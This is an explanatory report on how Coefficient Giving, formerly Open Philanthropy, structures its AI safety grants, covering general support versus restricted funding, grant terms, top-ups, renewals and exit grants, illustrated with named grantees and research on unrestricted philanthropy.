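# General support, multi-year terms, renewals and exit grants in Open Philanthropy's AI grantmaking

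## The funder, its AI grants and the stages of a grant

Coefficient Giving is a philanthropic organization that researches causes, looks for projects worth funding and recommends grants to the donors it works with. It was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It has funded work on the dangers of advanced AI since 2015 and is by far the largest funder of that work. For groups that depend on its grants, the terms can matter nearly as much as the amount: whether they can spend the money as they choose, how long it has to last, how much of their budget it covers, what they have to show to get more, and how much warning they get before the funding ends.

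### Where the money comes from

The organization began as a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana. According to GiveWell (2017), it became independent in June 2017. Tuna and Moskovitz intend to give away the vast majority of their wealth within their lifetimes. Their fortune supplied most of the $7 billion that the organization had given by September 2026. Smith (2026) reported that month, in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that it was on course to give $2 billion that year. It funds about a dozen causes, and AI, global health and farm animal welfare are among the large ones.

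When Open Philanthropy changed its name on 18 November 2025, it also changed whom it serves. It had worked mainly for Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving (2025) announced that its program areas would become funds open to other large donors, each fund pooling money for one cause. Those other donors had given more than $100 million in 2024. Alexander Berger, the chief executive, put their share at about 15 percent of the money the organization raised or directed that year in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (2025). His *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Coefficient Giving, 2026) reported more than $200 million from them in 2025, about a fifth of a total above $1 billion.

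Little of this outside money seems to have reached AI groups. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Major-Gift Fundraising* puts the total for the two years before the renaming at more than $300 million, mostly for global health. That may be changing. In the spring of 2026 the head of one of the AI teams wrote in a hiring appeal, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, that the organization was advising dozens of other AI safety funders, some of them able to give billions. The appeal didn't give an amount for their gifts, but it put Good Ventures' AI grants for the year at about $1 billion. For now Good Ventures pays for most of the AI grants, but if the other donors give more, it will have less of each grantee's budget to cover.

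Late in 2025 Coefficient Giving reported that Good Ventures' available assets had risen by roughly half since the end of 2023. In *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026), Coefficient Giving explained that it was spending faster because it expected more money later, from Good Ventures and from others, but warned that much of this money depended on the value of some very volatile assets and might never arrive. Four months later Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, announced a still larger pledge and gave the couple's wish to spend faster as the main reason. Both pledges went to global health, but Good Ventures also pays for most of the AI grants, so an AI group that counts on a renewal in 2028 is presumably exposed to the same swings in value.

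### The AI teams and what they spend

Three teams make most of the AI-related grants, and Berger described the work of each. The technical AI safety team funds research on making AI systems safer and measuring what they can do. In 2024, it spent roughly $25 million on tests of AI agents. The governance and policy team supports work on national policy, rules that companies set for themselves, and international coordination. One of its best-known grantees is Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the pace of AI progress. The capacity building team funds ways into the field, such as online courses, career coaching and mentorship programs, and also covers other global catastrophic risks. Emily Oehlsen, the organization's president, took over the AI work in March 2025. Later that year, Claire Zabel launched another team to plan for the chance that transformative AI arrives within a few years.

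Published totals for this grantmaking differ, mainly because they cover different things. The total in the chief executive's letter covers only the technical safety team's grants. Oehlsen's side of the organization published a broader total around September 2026, in Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), an outside digest for people seeking or giving money in the field, totals the public grants in two of the organization's funds.

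| What the total covers | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety team only (Coefficient Giving) | $46 million | $157 million | no figure |
| Technical AI safety, security and field-building (Coefficient Giving) | $168 million | $351 million | over $1 billion |
| Outside estimate (*AI safety funder bulletin*) | no figure | $400 million | $1 billion |

The growth in 2026 is steep on any of these counts. In August alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to this work, as much as in all of 2025. A single grant can now change the total substantially. The largest so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new organization led by Geoffrey Irving that does research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend.

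The middle row's label does not mention policy work, so the row may omit some of the governance team's grants. The row also counts commitments, so a three-year grant presumably enters in full in the year it is approved. Epoch AI's latest renewal, $68 million over three years, would then add $68 million to one year's total, although the group would spend perhaps a third of that in the year. Some of the rise may therefore reflect longer grants as well as more money per year, and the published totals do not show how much comes from each.

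The *AI safety funder bulletin* estimates that Open Philanthropy supplied roughly 70% of AI safety funding in 2025. The next largest funder that year, the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy, moved about $60 million. The same estimates imply that Open Philanthropy's share will fall to a little over half in 2026, because Longview and the new OpenAI Foundation are growing quickly. Many of these figures are guesses from public statements, and some money is counted twice where one funder gives through another, but errors of that size would not erase Open Philanthropy's lead.

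### Five stages

In Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, the organization divides a typical grant into five stages, with the warning that details vary from fund to fund.

The first stage is "strong interest". A grant investigator, who examines a possible grant and argues for it, finds a promising person or group and arranges a conversation. Staff find most grantees this way, though the organization also runs open calls for proposals. If the investigator wants to continue, they write a short note for a manager or another senior colleague, and the two agree on the most important questions to answer. This check comes early so that groups don't prepare detailed information for a grant that was never likely. Some funds use this stage only for large or complex grants. Staff also tend to skip it when an applicant has already sent a full proposal, or when the grant is "discretionary", meaning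 that a senior staff member recommends it from a small pool of money without the standard approval.

The terms of a grant start to form during the investigation. The investigator asks what the group wants to do, why that would help and what could go wrong. They also ask how much the group plans to request and what it would do with a larger or smaller sum. Most investigations take one to three months, though those for multi-year commitments usually take longer.

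At the conditional approval stage, the investigator expands the earlier note into a fuller case and submits it to a manager and senior leaders, who discuss it and decide whether to approve the grant. They sometimes want changes, such as a narrower focus or money for an extra hire, and the investigator then takes the revised plan back to the group. Coefficient Giving says it recently changed its procedures so that the people who know most about a grant make more of the decisions, and that by about September 2026 a typical grant needed active sign-off from only one person besides the investigator.

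The fourth stage, formal approval, exists because the organization that chooses a grant is usually a different legal entity from the one that pays it. Coefficient Giving LLC employs most of the staff and generally pays no grants directly. It sends a recommendation to its own grantmaking entity, Coefficient Giving Advisors, Inc., or to an outside partner such as the Good Ventures Foundation, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation or the National Philanthropic Trust. That body does the legal checks and decides whether to pay, and the money isn't guaranteed until it has decided. Coefficient Giving reports that over 99.5 percent of conditionally approved grants have been funded, and that in most of the exceptions the grantee had asked for the delay or cancellation. A group with conditional approval can reasonably start planning on the money, though it would be wise to wait for formal approval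 before making a commitment such as signing a lease.

The stage after payment is "evaluation and close". The organization does not ask for formal written reports by default, but the law requires brief ones for some grants, such as those to individuals, to companies or for lobbying. For most grants, the grantee instead reports progress to the investigator through a short call or form called a check-in, commonly every six months. When a grant eligible for renewal nears its end, a new investigation begins.

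### The vocabulary, through one invented grantee

Suppose six researchers start a group that tests AI systems for dangerous knowledge of chemistry. The funder first gives them $200,000 for one study. This is a *restricted grant*, which the group may spend only on the named project or purpose, so it cannot use the money to begin a second study or hire a fundraiser.

The study goes well, and the group receives $2 million in *general support*, unrestricted money that it may spend on its own priorities. The group hires the fundraiser. The grant has a *term* of two years, the period it is meant to cover. Ten months in, two strong engineers apply for jobs that the group cannot afford, and the funder adds a $400,000 *top-up*, extra money given before the term ends.

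When the term ends, the investigator examines the group again and recommends a *renewal*, a new grant for two more years. Toward the end of the renewal, the funder concludes that other groups now do the same work better. It makes a final *exit grant* of $700,000, which gives the group about a year to find other donors, shrink or close in an orderly way.

More than one of these terms can apply to the same grant. A renewal or top-up may be restricted or unrestricted, and a restricted grant may run longer than a general support grant.

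### What the public can see

If the group had been real, the public would have seen at most five entries on a website. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, the organization published a page for most grants from 2012 to mid-2025, with a brief summary of the grantee's work. Each fund now has its own database. Entries usually appear within a few months of the grant, though staff sometimes wait for the grantee to announce it first.

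In March 2025, Open Philanthropy recommended $37,000 to SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, to study how a group of human experts would do on a virology test designed for AI models, according to the copy of the grant summary in Longterm Wiki's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements*. The summary includes the recipient, amount, month and purpose, and a sentence on why the comparison would be useful. It doesn't include the grant's term, the reasons for the amount, or whether anyone had doubts and who they were. It also omits SecureBio's total budget, so readers can't work out what share of it the grant covered.

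The databases also have gaps. Staff sometimes group similar grants into one entry, and in rare cases they leave out a grant because publicity could endanger the grantee or harm its work, especially in sensitive political settings. A larger gap is money from outside donors. Berger wrote in March 2025 that the grants database generally left out funding the organization advised on for anyone but Good Ventures, and that it gave an "increasingly inaccurate picture" of the whole. In 2025, the technical safety team alone made more than 200 grants, according to the chief executive's letter, while the *AI safety funder bulletin* counted 226 public grants across the two funds. Unless the other AI teams made almost no grants that year, many grants are missing from the public count or included in grouped entries.

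All this limits what anyone can infer from the dates and amounts of a grantee's grants. Two entries ten months apart could be a grant and its top-up, or two separate projects. A long gap after a grant could mean that the funder ended its support, that another donor took over with the funder's advice, or that the next entry has not yet appeared.

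## Deciding between general support and a grant for a project

Even a brief public grant entry nearly always shows whether the grantee may spend the money as it likes. The title usually either ends in "General Support" or names a project. The label reflects a decision about who sets priorities during the grant and who bears the loss if the plan turns out badly.

A funder that restricts a grant keeps some control over priorities, and the restriction has legal force. According to *Honoring Donor's Intent*, a guide from the US law firm Taft, an unhappy donor or a state attorney general can take legal action against a charity that breaks a restriction. Restrictions can also stop making sense, and the guide gives the example of a fund for smallpox research. In AI, a purpose can go out of date much faster. Suppose a group has a two-year grant to build a difficult test of hacking skills, and eight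 months into the grant a new model solves every problem in the test. The group would need the funder's consent before spending the remaining money on something else.

With general support, the group could change course. It could also pay rent, hire an accountant or save some of the money, which makes it easier to plan beyond the current project. The funder takes on more risk, because its money may fund work that it never examined or doesn't much like.

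### The higher bar for general support

Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals: AI governance*, which was already open in 2024, invited applications for research projects, training or mentorship programs, general support, and other projects. General support was for existing organizations with a proven record in their area. Open Philanthropy held them to a higher standard than applicants for project money, explaining that general support requests were broader in scope and more complex to assess. An investigator has to form a view of nearly everything the organization does, whereas for a project they can concentrate on one plan and the people who will carry it out.

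Open Philanthropy also expected the organization's future plans to resemble its past successes. A group whose plans diverged significantly was told to seek a project grant. This is sensible because five good reports on export controls are decent evidence that a sixth will be good, but much weaker evidence that the same people could run a training program. The slightly odd result is that general support, which best allows a group to change direction, goes to groups that don't plan to. The group can still change its plans after the grant is paid, and the funder's main remaining control is over the renewal.

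The funder also looked for sound management, including up-to-date financial records and an appropriate runway (the number of months an organization can operate on the money it holds). It wanted signs of good planning, such as a history of finishing projects on time and within budget, and a clear account of how the money would help reduce catastrophic risks from AI. Successful applicants would have many of these features, but not necessarily all. It makes sense to care more about a group's financial habits when the money is unrestricted, because a project grant comes with a budget that the investigator can check line by line.

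The rules restricted new organizations most. Open Philanthropy discouraged proposals to found groups with broad aims, though it would consider a focused project inside a new group. The most natural way for a new group to get general support was to do well on a project first, usually with a fairly small and short grant. The higher bar for general support also gives older groups a reason to present some of their ordinary work as a project, though how often they do so isn't public.

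Open Philanthropy could give general support only to organizations with US tax status as a 501(c)(3) or 501(c)(4), or to foreign equivalents of a 501(c)(3). A 501(c)(3) is a charity, and a 501(c)(4) is a "social welfare" organization, which has much more freedom to lobby. Companies were not eligible, but the funder read "organization" broadly, so a university lab or a project under another charity's legal umbrella could qualify.

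Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals: AI Governance* closed on 25 January 2026 with the wording of its rules on general support unchanged. The first stage had become harder to pass, because in October 2024 the funder had more applications than staff could handle and raised its bar for inviting applicants further. It said it closed the call so that staff could spend more time finding and filling important gaps themselves. It expected to open more AI governance calls but had not decided when. Groups that already had a grant lost less than newcomers did, because the funder had always advised them to contact their last investigator before filling in the form.

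Notices of later AI calls emphasize projects and areas of work. In March, UC Santa Cruz's *Open call* (2026) described a capacity-building call for projects such as helping new people into the field. In June, Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) announced a $10–30 million call for work on how AI will affect health and wellbeing, especially in poorer countries. The call covers research, policy development, implementation and field-building. It isn't clear whether the standard for general support has changed since the governance call closed.

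### Grants of each kind

The table lists six grants that Open Philanthropy recommended.

| Recipient | Amount | What the money was for |
|---|---|---|
| London Initiative for Safe AI | $1,647,005 | General support |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | $3,000,000 over two years | General support |
| RAND Corporation | $6,000,000 | Use at its president's discretion |
| Mila | $2,000,000 over two years | The institute's research on AI safety |
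| University of Oxford | $264,666 over two years | A project on protecting advanced AI systems from cyber theft |
| ETH Zürich | $130,000 | A benchmark of AI agents' ability to carry out adversarial attacks |

The London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) is a research center that supports AI safety researchers in the city. Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI — General Support (2025)* records the March 2025 grant in the table and an earlier one of £640,000 over two years for a coworking space. Open Philanthropy also recommended £563,600 in general support in July 2024. The coworking grant probably came before that, since the July entry mentions support from November 2023. If so, LISA followed the expected route, from project funding to general support and then to a general support grant more than twice as large. Restricting the first grant to a coworking space may not have limited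 LISA much, because a shared workspace is a large part of what such a center provides.

Americans for Responsible Innovation lobbies the US Congress on AI. Longterm Wiki lists it as a 501(c)(4) founded in 2023. Its grant is in the old database, which ended in mid-2025, so the group had only about two years of work to show. The funder may accept a short "proven track record" in a young field, or it may also have counted the leaders' earlier work. Open Philanthropy also recommended general support, in the same amount and over the same period, for the Center for Responsible Innovation, which does policy research and education.

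General support doesn't always mean that Open Philanthropy was satisfied with the whole organization. It gave general support to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute even though its staff had serious doubts about the institute's research, and exit grants can also be unrestricted.

The money for RAND, a large US research organization, falls between general support and a project grant. RAND could not spend it freely, but its president, Jason Matheny, could choose the purpose. For a similar gift of $2.5 million, Open Philanthropy cited Matheny's earlier work on technology and security, in government and at a research center. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* reports that Matheny divided another $2.5 million among several programs, including a graduate school and a new center for China studies. This approach seems reasonable when a funder has strong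 evidence about one person and much less about the thousands of others at the institution. It also makes the case for the money depend on that person staying.

### Why universities and companies usually get restricted money

Most of a university's work has nothing to do with catastrophic risks from AI. If Oxford received $264,666 in general support, it could spend the money on the library or the chemistry department. Open Philanthropy instead specified a project and its two leaders, Brianna Rosen and Ciaran Martin. For its grant to ETH Zürich, a Swiss university, it likewise named the professor, Florian Tramèr, and described the benchmark, a standard test for comparing AI systems. Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, has more freedom because it can choose which safety research to do, but it can't spend the grant on its other work.

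Under the broad reading of "organization", a funder that trusts a whole lab could also give it unrestricted money. Project grants are simpler when the funder's evidence is about one professor and one idea.

The legal limit rules out general support for companies. Open Philanthropy was willing to make restricted grants for projects inside for-profit companies, but expected to do so rarely, "for logistical reasons" that it didn't explain. A likely reason is that charitable money has to serve a charitable purpose, while a company could use unrestricted money to increase its owners' profits. The legally required reports on such grants are also easier to write about a defined project. Coefficient Giving's later call on AI for forecasting was also open to companies. According to Triple Funds, a site that lists funding calls, for-profit applicants and individuals were held to a higher standard than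 nonprofits.

### When a restriction changes nothing

Restricting a grant to one purpose may have less effect than it seems to, because a group that receives a dollar for that purpose can move a dollar of its own to another. The restriction changes the group's spending only if the group would otherwise have spent less than the grant amount on that purpose.

Suppose a group has $1 million in unrestricted donations and prefers to spend 60 percent of its budget on testing AI models and 40 percent on policy work, whatever the size of the budget. A funder that cares only about testing offers it either $500,000 or $2 million.

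| | Spent on testing | Spent on policy |
|---|---|---|
| No grant | $600,000 | $400,000 |
| $500,000, unrestricted | $900,000 | $600,000 |
| $500,000, for testing only | $900,000 | $600,000 |
| $2 million, unrestricted | $1,800,000 | $1,200,000 |
| $2 million, for testing only | $2,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

The smaller grant has the same effect whether it is general support or restricted to testing. If it is restricted, the group spends all $500,000 on testing, as promised, but cuts its own spending on testing from $600,000 to $400,000 and moves the other $200,000 to policy. An honest report to the funder would show the whole grant going to testing, even though the funder had, in effect, paid for more policy work.

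The larger grant does bind, because the group would otherwise spend $1.8 million of its $3 million on testing and must now spend $2 million. In this example, the restriction begins to bind when the grant passes $1.5 million. More generally, a restriction binds when the grant is a larger share of the total budget than the group would have chosen to spend on that purpose. If this group wanted to spend only 10 percent of its budget on testing, a restricted grant of about $112,000 would be enough to change its plans.

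The arithmetic assumes that the group can reallocate the rest of its budget. If other donors had restricted their $400,000 to policy, or if the testing staff had long contracts, the group would have less room to adjust. A restriction most clearly affects spending when nobody else would pay for the project. ETH Zürich probably hadn't set aside $130,000 of its own for the benchmark, so it had no money to shift elsewhere when the grant arrived. Mila is harder to judge, since its grant might have replaced money that the institute would have spent on safety research anyway.

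When a funder supplies much of a grantee's budget, its restrictions are more likely to change what the grantee does than those of a donor who gives 5 percent. The larger funder therefore has more reason to be sure that its choice of project is better than the grantee's.

### What research on foundations has found

Foundations used to be fairly open about preferring projects. *Nearly Half of Large Foundations Shun Unrestricted Grants, Study Finds* (Wilhelm, 2007) reported on a survey of 79 chief executives of wealthy US foundations. Forty-nine percent leaned toward program grants, 16 percent leaned toward unrestricted grants, and the rest had no preference.

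By 2020 foundation leaders' attitudes had changed more than their grants. The Center for Effective Philanthropy, a US nonprofit that studies funders, surveyed 168 foundation chief executives, 105 program officers and 212 nonprofit leaders just before the pandemic. Buteau, Marotta and colleagues (2020) found in *New Attitudes, Old Practices* that 63 percent of the chief executives favored giving multi-year general support to more grantees. Yet only 12.4 percent of the grants in the center's data from the previous ten years were both unrestricted and multi-year. The researchers found no common obstacle to making such grants. Most chief executives whose foundations gave none said these grants did not fit their approach.

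Among nonprofit leaders who had received multi-year general support, 66 percent said it helped them plan for the future, far more than mentioned any other benefit. About a quarter said it helped them invest in staff. Project grants are often worse for this because they may not cover a fair share of rent and administration. Of the foundations that made project grants, 56 percent at least sometimes capped these overhead costs, and the median cap was 15 percent of the grant. The surveys had response rates of 28 to 35 percent. Grantees also have an obvious reason to praise flexible grants, though their preference for being able to plan is plausible.

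The unrestricted share of US foundation grants to nonprofits rose from 30 percent in 2016 to 42 percent in 2022, according to *How do nonprofits use cash windfalls?* (Walsh, 2025). The best evidence on the effects of unrestricted giving comes from the gifts of MacKenzie Scott, a philanthropist who has given more than $19 billion to over 2,000 organizations with no restrictions on use.

The Center for Effective Philanthropy followed MacKenzie Scott's gifts for three years. Its final study, *Breaking the Mold* (Smith Arrillaga, Buteau and colleagues, 2025), surveyed 813 recipients, 43 percent of those invited, and compared recipients' tax filings with those of similar nonprofits. The median gift was $5 million, equal to 77 percent of the recipient's budget the year before. Seventy percent of nonprofit leaders said the gift had significantly strengthened, or would strengthen, their ability to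 achieve their mission, and 81 percent reported no challenges with it. Only 7 percent expected a lot of difficulty covering the continuing costs of what the gift had started, although 62 percent of foundation leaders in a separate survey named a funding cliff as a main drawback of Scott's approach. The center had received $10 million from Scott, but other donors paid for the research.

These results are encouraging, but they combine the effect of a gift's size with the effect of its flexibility. A nonprofit that suddenly receives most of a year's budget will probably do more and feel more secure, even if the money has conditions. The study did not compare unrestricted gifts with restricted ones of the same size, so it did not isolate the value of flexibility.

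Walsh, an economist at Harvard, tried to measure the effect of the restrictions themselves more directly. Walsh matched each of 567 nonprofits that received Scott's gifts between 2020 and 2022 to four others with similar finances, then compared how the two groups changed after the gift. Walsh was testing the "nonprofit starvation cycle", a popular theory that donors restrict their gifts to projects, so charities spend too little on administration and savings, their work suffers, and donors give less. If restrictions had been holding overhead down, its share of spending should have risen when the unrestricted money arrived.

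Overhead's share of spending did not rise after Scott's gifts, even at nonprofits that had depended more on restricted money. Recipients gave away about a quarter of their new spending as grants and spent the rest in much the same proportions as before. The earlier restrictions therefore don't seem to have limited their spending, at least on overhead. However, the test relies on a simplified model of how nonprofits spend, and Scott's team chose financially stable organizations, which are less likely to have underfunded their overhead.

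The two studies seem to disagree about savings. Smith Arrillaga and colleagues found that, two years after the gift, recipients had twice as many months of cash reserves as similar nonprofits, while Walsh found no increase in savings relative to spending. They measured reserves differently and used different samples. Walsh matched recipients on several years of earlier finances, so Walsh's comparison is probably the better guide to the gifts' effects.

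Walsh did find that pay was higher two years after the gift, by 9 percent for the highest-paid employee, 13.6 percent for the next four, and 5.8 percent for other staff. Walsh sees the increases at the top as a possible sign that managers used some of the money for their own benefit, but acknowledges that better pay may also have kept good people or made them more productive. The second explanation is somewhat plausible for AI safety groups, which compete for staff with very rich companies.

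A study of US arts and culture nonprofits from 2011 to 2018 provides clearer evidence against restrictions. According to a summary in The NonProfit Times, ChiaKo Hung and Jessica Berrett found that nonprofits with more restricted money produced less, especially when the restrictions were permanent. But a two-year project grant is much milder than a permanent restriction, and weaker organizations may attract more restrictions in the first place. None of this research is about AI safety groups. Scott's recipients had a median staff of 50 and often provided direct services, so the findings can't show how a new research group of six would use unrestricted money.

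### When to restrict anyway

According to *On the association between donor-imposed financial inflexibility and future donations* (Surysekar, Turner and Wheatley, 2015), donors restrict gifts mainly because they have preferences about how the money is used or want a way to monitor managers. Both reasons apply to AI grants.

A funder may have good evidence about one project and almost none about the organization around it. It may have read a researcher's papers and spoken to people who use them, but not know how the director budgets or whether the other teams are any good. Finding out could take months and still leave the funder unsure. A restricted grant lets the funder act on what it knows, and the project then provides evidence for a later decision about general support. This is probably the strongest argument for the higher bar.

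A separate problem is that the funder may disagree with some of the grantee's work. One program officer told Buteau and colleagues that the foundation could give multi-year general support only if it couldn't imagine the grantee doing anything with the money that the foundation wouldn't support. That test is hard to meet in AI policy, where a group might do excellent research on model testing and also campaign for a law that the funder thinks is a mistake. Restricting the grant to research keeps the funder's name off the campaign, but it reduces the money for the campaign only if it makes the group spend more on research than it would with general support. A funder that believes the campaign does real harm may therefore have to give less, or nothing.

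If the disagreement is mild, the funder can restrict the grant to one program and let the grantee decide how to use the money within it, as in Mila's case. Some foundation chief executives in the same survey described their flexible project grants this way. A safety team with such a grant could drop a failing study and start a better one without asking permission, but it couldn't use the money to keep the institute running if another large donor left.

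## Setting the length of a grant

Whether or not a grant is restricted, the investigator also has to decide how long a period to fund at once. A longer term makes it easier for the group to hire people and plan their work, but the funder has to commit the money before knowing how that work will turn out.

### The usual first grant

The clearest public guidance comes from the AI governance call that closed in January 2026. When funding a project or organization for the first time, Coefficient Giving typically preferred to give $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, or $200,000 to $4 million in total, but it set no maximum. It would consider a renewal, possibly a larger one, after seeing more evidence of success.

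Two grants to policy groups fit this range, and neither entry mentions earlier support. Open Philanthropy recommended $3 million over two years to Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies Congress on AI. It recommended about half as much, also over two years, to the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a think tank that promotes international cooperation on catastrophic risks.

The lower limit was less strict. Open Philanthropy wanted other donors to fund projects that needed less than $200,000 a year, but it accepted applications that those donors had rejected. It also recommended $212,510 over two years, about half the minimum annual rate, for AI Risk Explorer, a website about AI risk scenarios.

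If a project clearly succeeded early, the funder might offer a top-up to let it expand before the first term ended. Top-ups make a small first grant less limiting for a good group. They also suit a cautious funder, because adding money to a grant that is going well is much easier than recovering money from one that isn't.

The term also affects how long the decision takes. Coefficient Giving says that complex and multi-year commitments usually take four to six months to investigate, compared with one to three months for a typical grant, and often need more than the usual 20 hours or so of the grantee's time. It doesn't define "multi-year", but two-year grants are so common that it may mainly mean larger or longer ones.

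These figures may also be out of date. Coefficient Giving shortened its investigations in 2026. That year it approved $10 million only 12 days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, to help him start an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Coefficient Giving called this an initial grant and didn't say how long it would last.

### Terms in the grant record

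The table lists twelve AI grants with published terms.

| Recipient | Date | Amount | Term | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Human-Compatible AI, UC Berkeley | August 2016 | $5,555,550 | 5 years | Launch of a center |
| OpenAI | March 2017 | $30,000,000 | 3 years | General support |
| Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | July 2018 | Up to £13,428,434 | 3 years | Several named programs |
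| Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Georgetown | January 2019 | $55,000,000 | 5 years | Launch of a center |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI | January 2021 | $11,955,246 | 5 years | Renewal for the center |
| Redwood Research | August 2022 | $10,700,000 | 18 months | General support |
| FAR.AI | April 2024 | $2,160,000 | 3 years | General support |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | 2023–2025 | $3,000,000 | 2 years | General support |
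| Simon Institute | 2025 or earlier | $1,461,194 | 2 years | General support |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | April 2025 | $11,510,081 | 2 years | General support |
| FAR.AI | September 2025 | $28,675,000 | 3 years | Expansion of research and other programs |
| Redwood Research | 2026 | Over $70,000,000 | 2 years | Expansion of its work |

The five grants made before 2022 averaged just over four years and the other seven just over two, assuming that the Simon Institute's grant is fairly recent. The earlier average is higher partly because it includes all three five-year grants, which went to university centers. Two of those grants were to launch a center. None of the later grants in the table went to a university. Without the three university grants, terms range from 18 months to three years, and the two remaining early grants were for three years, like both of FAR.AI's.

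The sample is too small to show a trend. It also overrepresents large and well-known grants, and many entries don't include a term. For example, when Open Philanthropy first supported Redwood, in 2021, it recommended four general support grants totaling $9.42 million without saying how long the money should last.

Two cases suggest that when the funder becomes more confident in a group, it mostly gives more per year and changes the term little. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does technical safety research, received general support in 2024 of $720,000 a year for three years, according to Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI*, which also notes that the amount changed in July 2025. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI* entry for September 2025 lists an expansion grant of about $9.6 million a year, also for three years. Redwood's annual rate rose about fivefold between 2022 and 2026, while its term rose from 18 months to two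 years. This pattern fits the governance call, which mentioned the possibility of a larger renewal but not a longer one.

Apart from the range for first grants in that call, the AI teams don't seem to have published a general rule on terms in 2025 or 2026. In its update of about September 2026, Coefficient Giving described faster decisions and bigger grants. Most of its grants above $20 million for global catastrophic risks date from 2026. The update gives the terms of two grants, two years for Redwood and three for Epoch AI, but not the term of the $160 million for Resolution. University at Albany's *Co-Efficient Giving* lists a two-year time frame for the 2026 call on health and wellbeing, but that call seems to come from the organization's global health side.

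### Why the early grants were long

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor, leads the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). He expected it to spend $1.5–2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year, and did not plan to announce a center without substantial new funding. Open Philanthropy knew of no other funder likely to provide that funding soon. It thought long-term support would help Russell recruit, and recommended an average of about $1.1 million a year for five years.

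When it recommended the grant, Open Philanthropy also forecast a 50% chance that, two years later, CHAI would be spending at least $2 million a year and would have a reasonably good reputation in the field with at least one of the funder's technical advisers. It still committed to three years beyond that point, presumably because it thought a shorter commitment would make success less likely.

CHAI got more money before the five years ended. According to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley*, a $200,000 supplement in November 2019 paid for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. The renewal came in January 2021, about seven months before the first term would have ended if it ran from the award date. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley* entry for the renewal says the longer commitment and increased funding would let CHAI expand its research and student training. The renewal averages about $2.4 million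 a year, including the funder's April 2024 change to the amount.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a think tank at Georgetown University that advises policymakers on AI and other technologies. Open Philanthropy said its $55 million grant to CSET was large partly because starting a center required a long commitment. It also said it would need to reconsider its support for the center's future plans if the founding director, Jason Matheny, left.

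Matheny did leave, and now runs RAND. Under the next director, Dewey Murdick, Open Philanthropy raised its grant by $42 million, a top-up on a very different scale from CHAI's. CSET announced total funding of more than $100 million for 2019 to 2025. According to CSET, Murdick told a reporter that the first round was "basically a risk" that had been working. Open Philanthropy may well have reconsidered the grant when Matheny left, but if so, it decided to give more.

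The three-year, $30 million grant to OpenAI, then a nonprofit, came with a seat on its board for Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership, especially from influence over OpenAI's approach to safety, and less from the money. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week. Influence of this kind takes time to build, and one year would have given little time to test it.

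Open Philanthropy found it very hard to plan ten or more years ahead. It therefore preferred working closely with an important organization over backing any one line of research, because the relationship would help it react to many possible futures. That is an argument for a longer commitment to an organization, even in an unpredictable field, but only if the organization stays close to the funder's goals.

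Redwood, a technical AI safety lab, received a much shorter commitment. In August 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended 18 months of general support, at about $7 million a year. It didn't explain the length, but Redwood was still quite new. Open Philanthropy later added $5.3 million, again without a term. Longterm Wiki's *Grant zlYR-k8r4n* dates this addition to June 2023, ten months into the 18-month grant, so it might have been a top-up or an early renewal.

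### What a multi-year grant commits the funder to

A three-year grant might be paid in full at the start, or it might be a first payment with a plan to make two more. The difference matters a lot to a group about to sign a lease, but the grant agreements that would specify the arrangement aren't public.

OpenAI's grant was described as $10 million a year, which suggests yearly payments, although the figure might only be the yearly budget. Open Philanthropy planned informal reviews each year and a deeper one at the end of the grant, when it would consider a renewal. It apparently didn't intend to decide every year whether to continue.

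Open Philanthropy made a weaker promise to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied global catastrophic risks. It recommended a series of awards worth up to £13.4 million over three years, much of it for recruiting and keeping staff. It committed about $12.3 million of this and made the rest conditional on successful hiring. It updated the amount five times between November 2018 and January 2021. The institute therefore could not safely have budgeted for the full £13.4 million at the start.

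Single payments may be more common than instalments. Coefficient Giving lists "multiple payments" with unusual structures and special compliance rules as features that can slow formal approval. This is weak evidence, and it doesn't show how often the AI teams pay a grant in instalments.

Paying the whole grant at the start protects the grantee, until the term ends, from a fall in Good Ventures' assets or a change in the funder's priorities. Once it has paid, the funder can do little except refuse to renew, unless the agreement lets it recover unspent money. A funder that pays in instalments may be able to stop paying before the term ends, depending on the grant's conditions. A group offered a three-year grant should ask when the payments arrive and what could stop them.

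### What speaks for a long term

The most common reason given for longer grants is hiring. A good researcher with an offer from an AI company may not want a job whose funding ends in ten months. The problem is worse for universities, because a doctoral student usually needs several years of support. FAR.AI wrote in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that its new funding would help it offer competitive, long-term positions and build programs that outlast a single funding cycle. But it credited the variety of its funders as well as their commitments, so its statement doesn't isolate the effect of long terms, and a grantee is likely to speak well of its funding anyway.

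Open Philanthropy's *FAR AI* entry for events and outreach shows a two-year grant in 2024. The group's coworking office received a three-year grant that year. The funder gave no reason for the difference, but a longer term for the office makes sense because a group can cancel next year's workshop more easily than it can get out of a lease.

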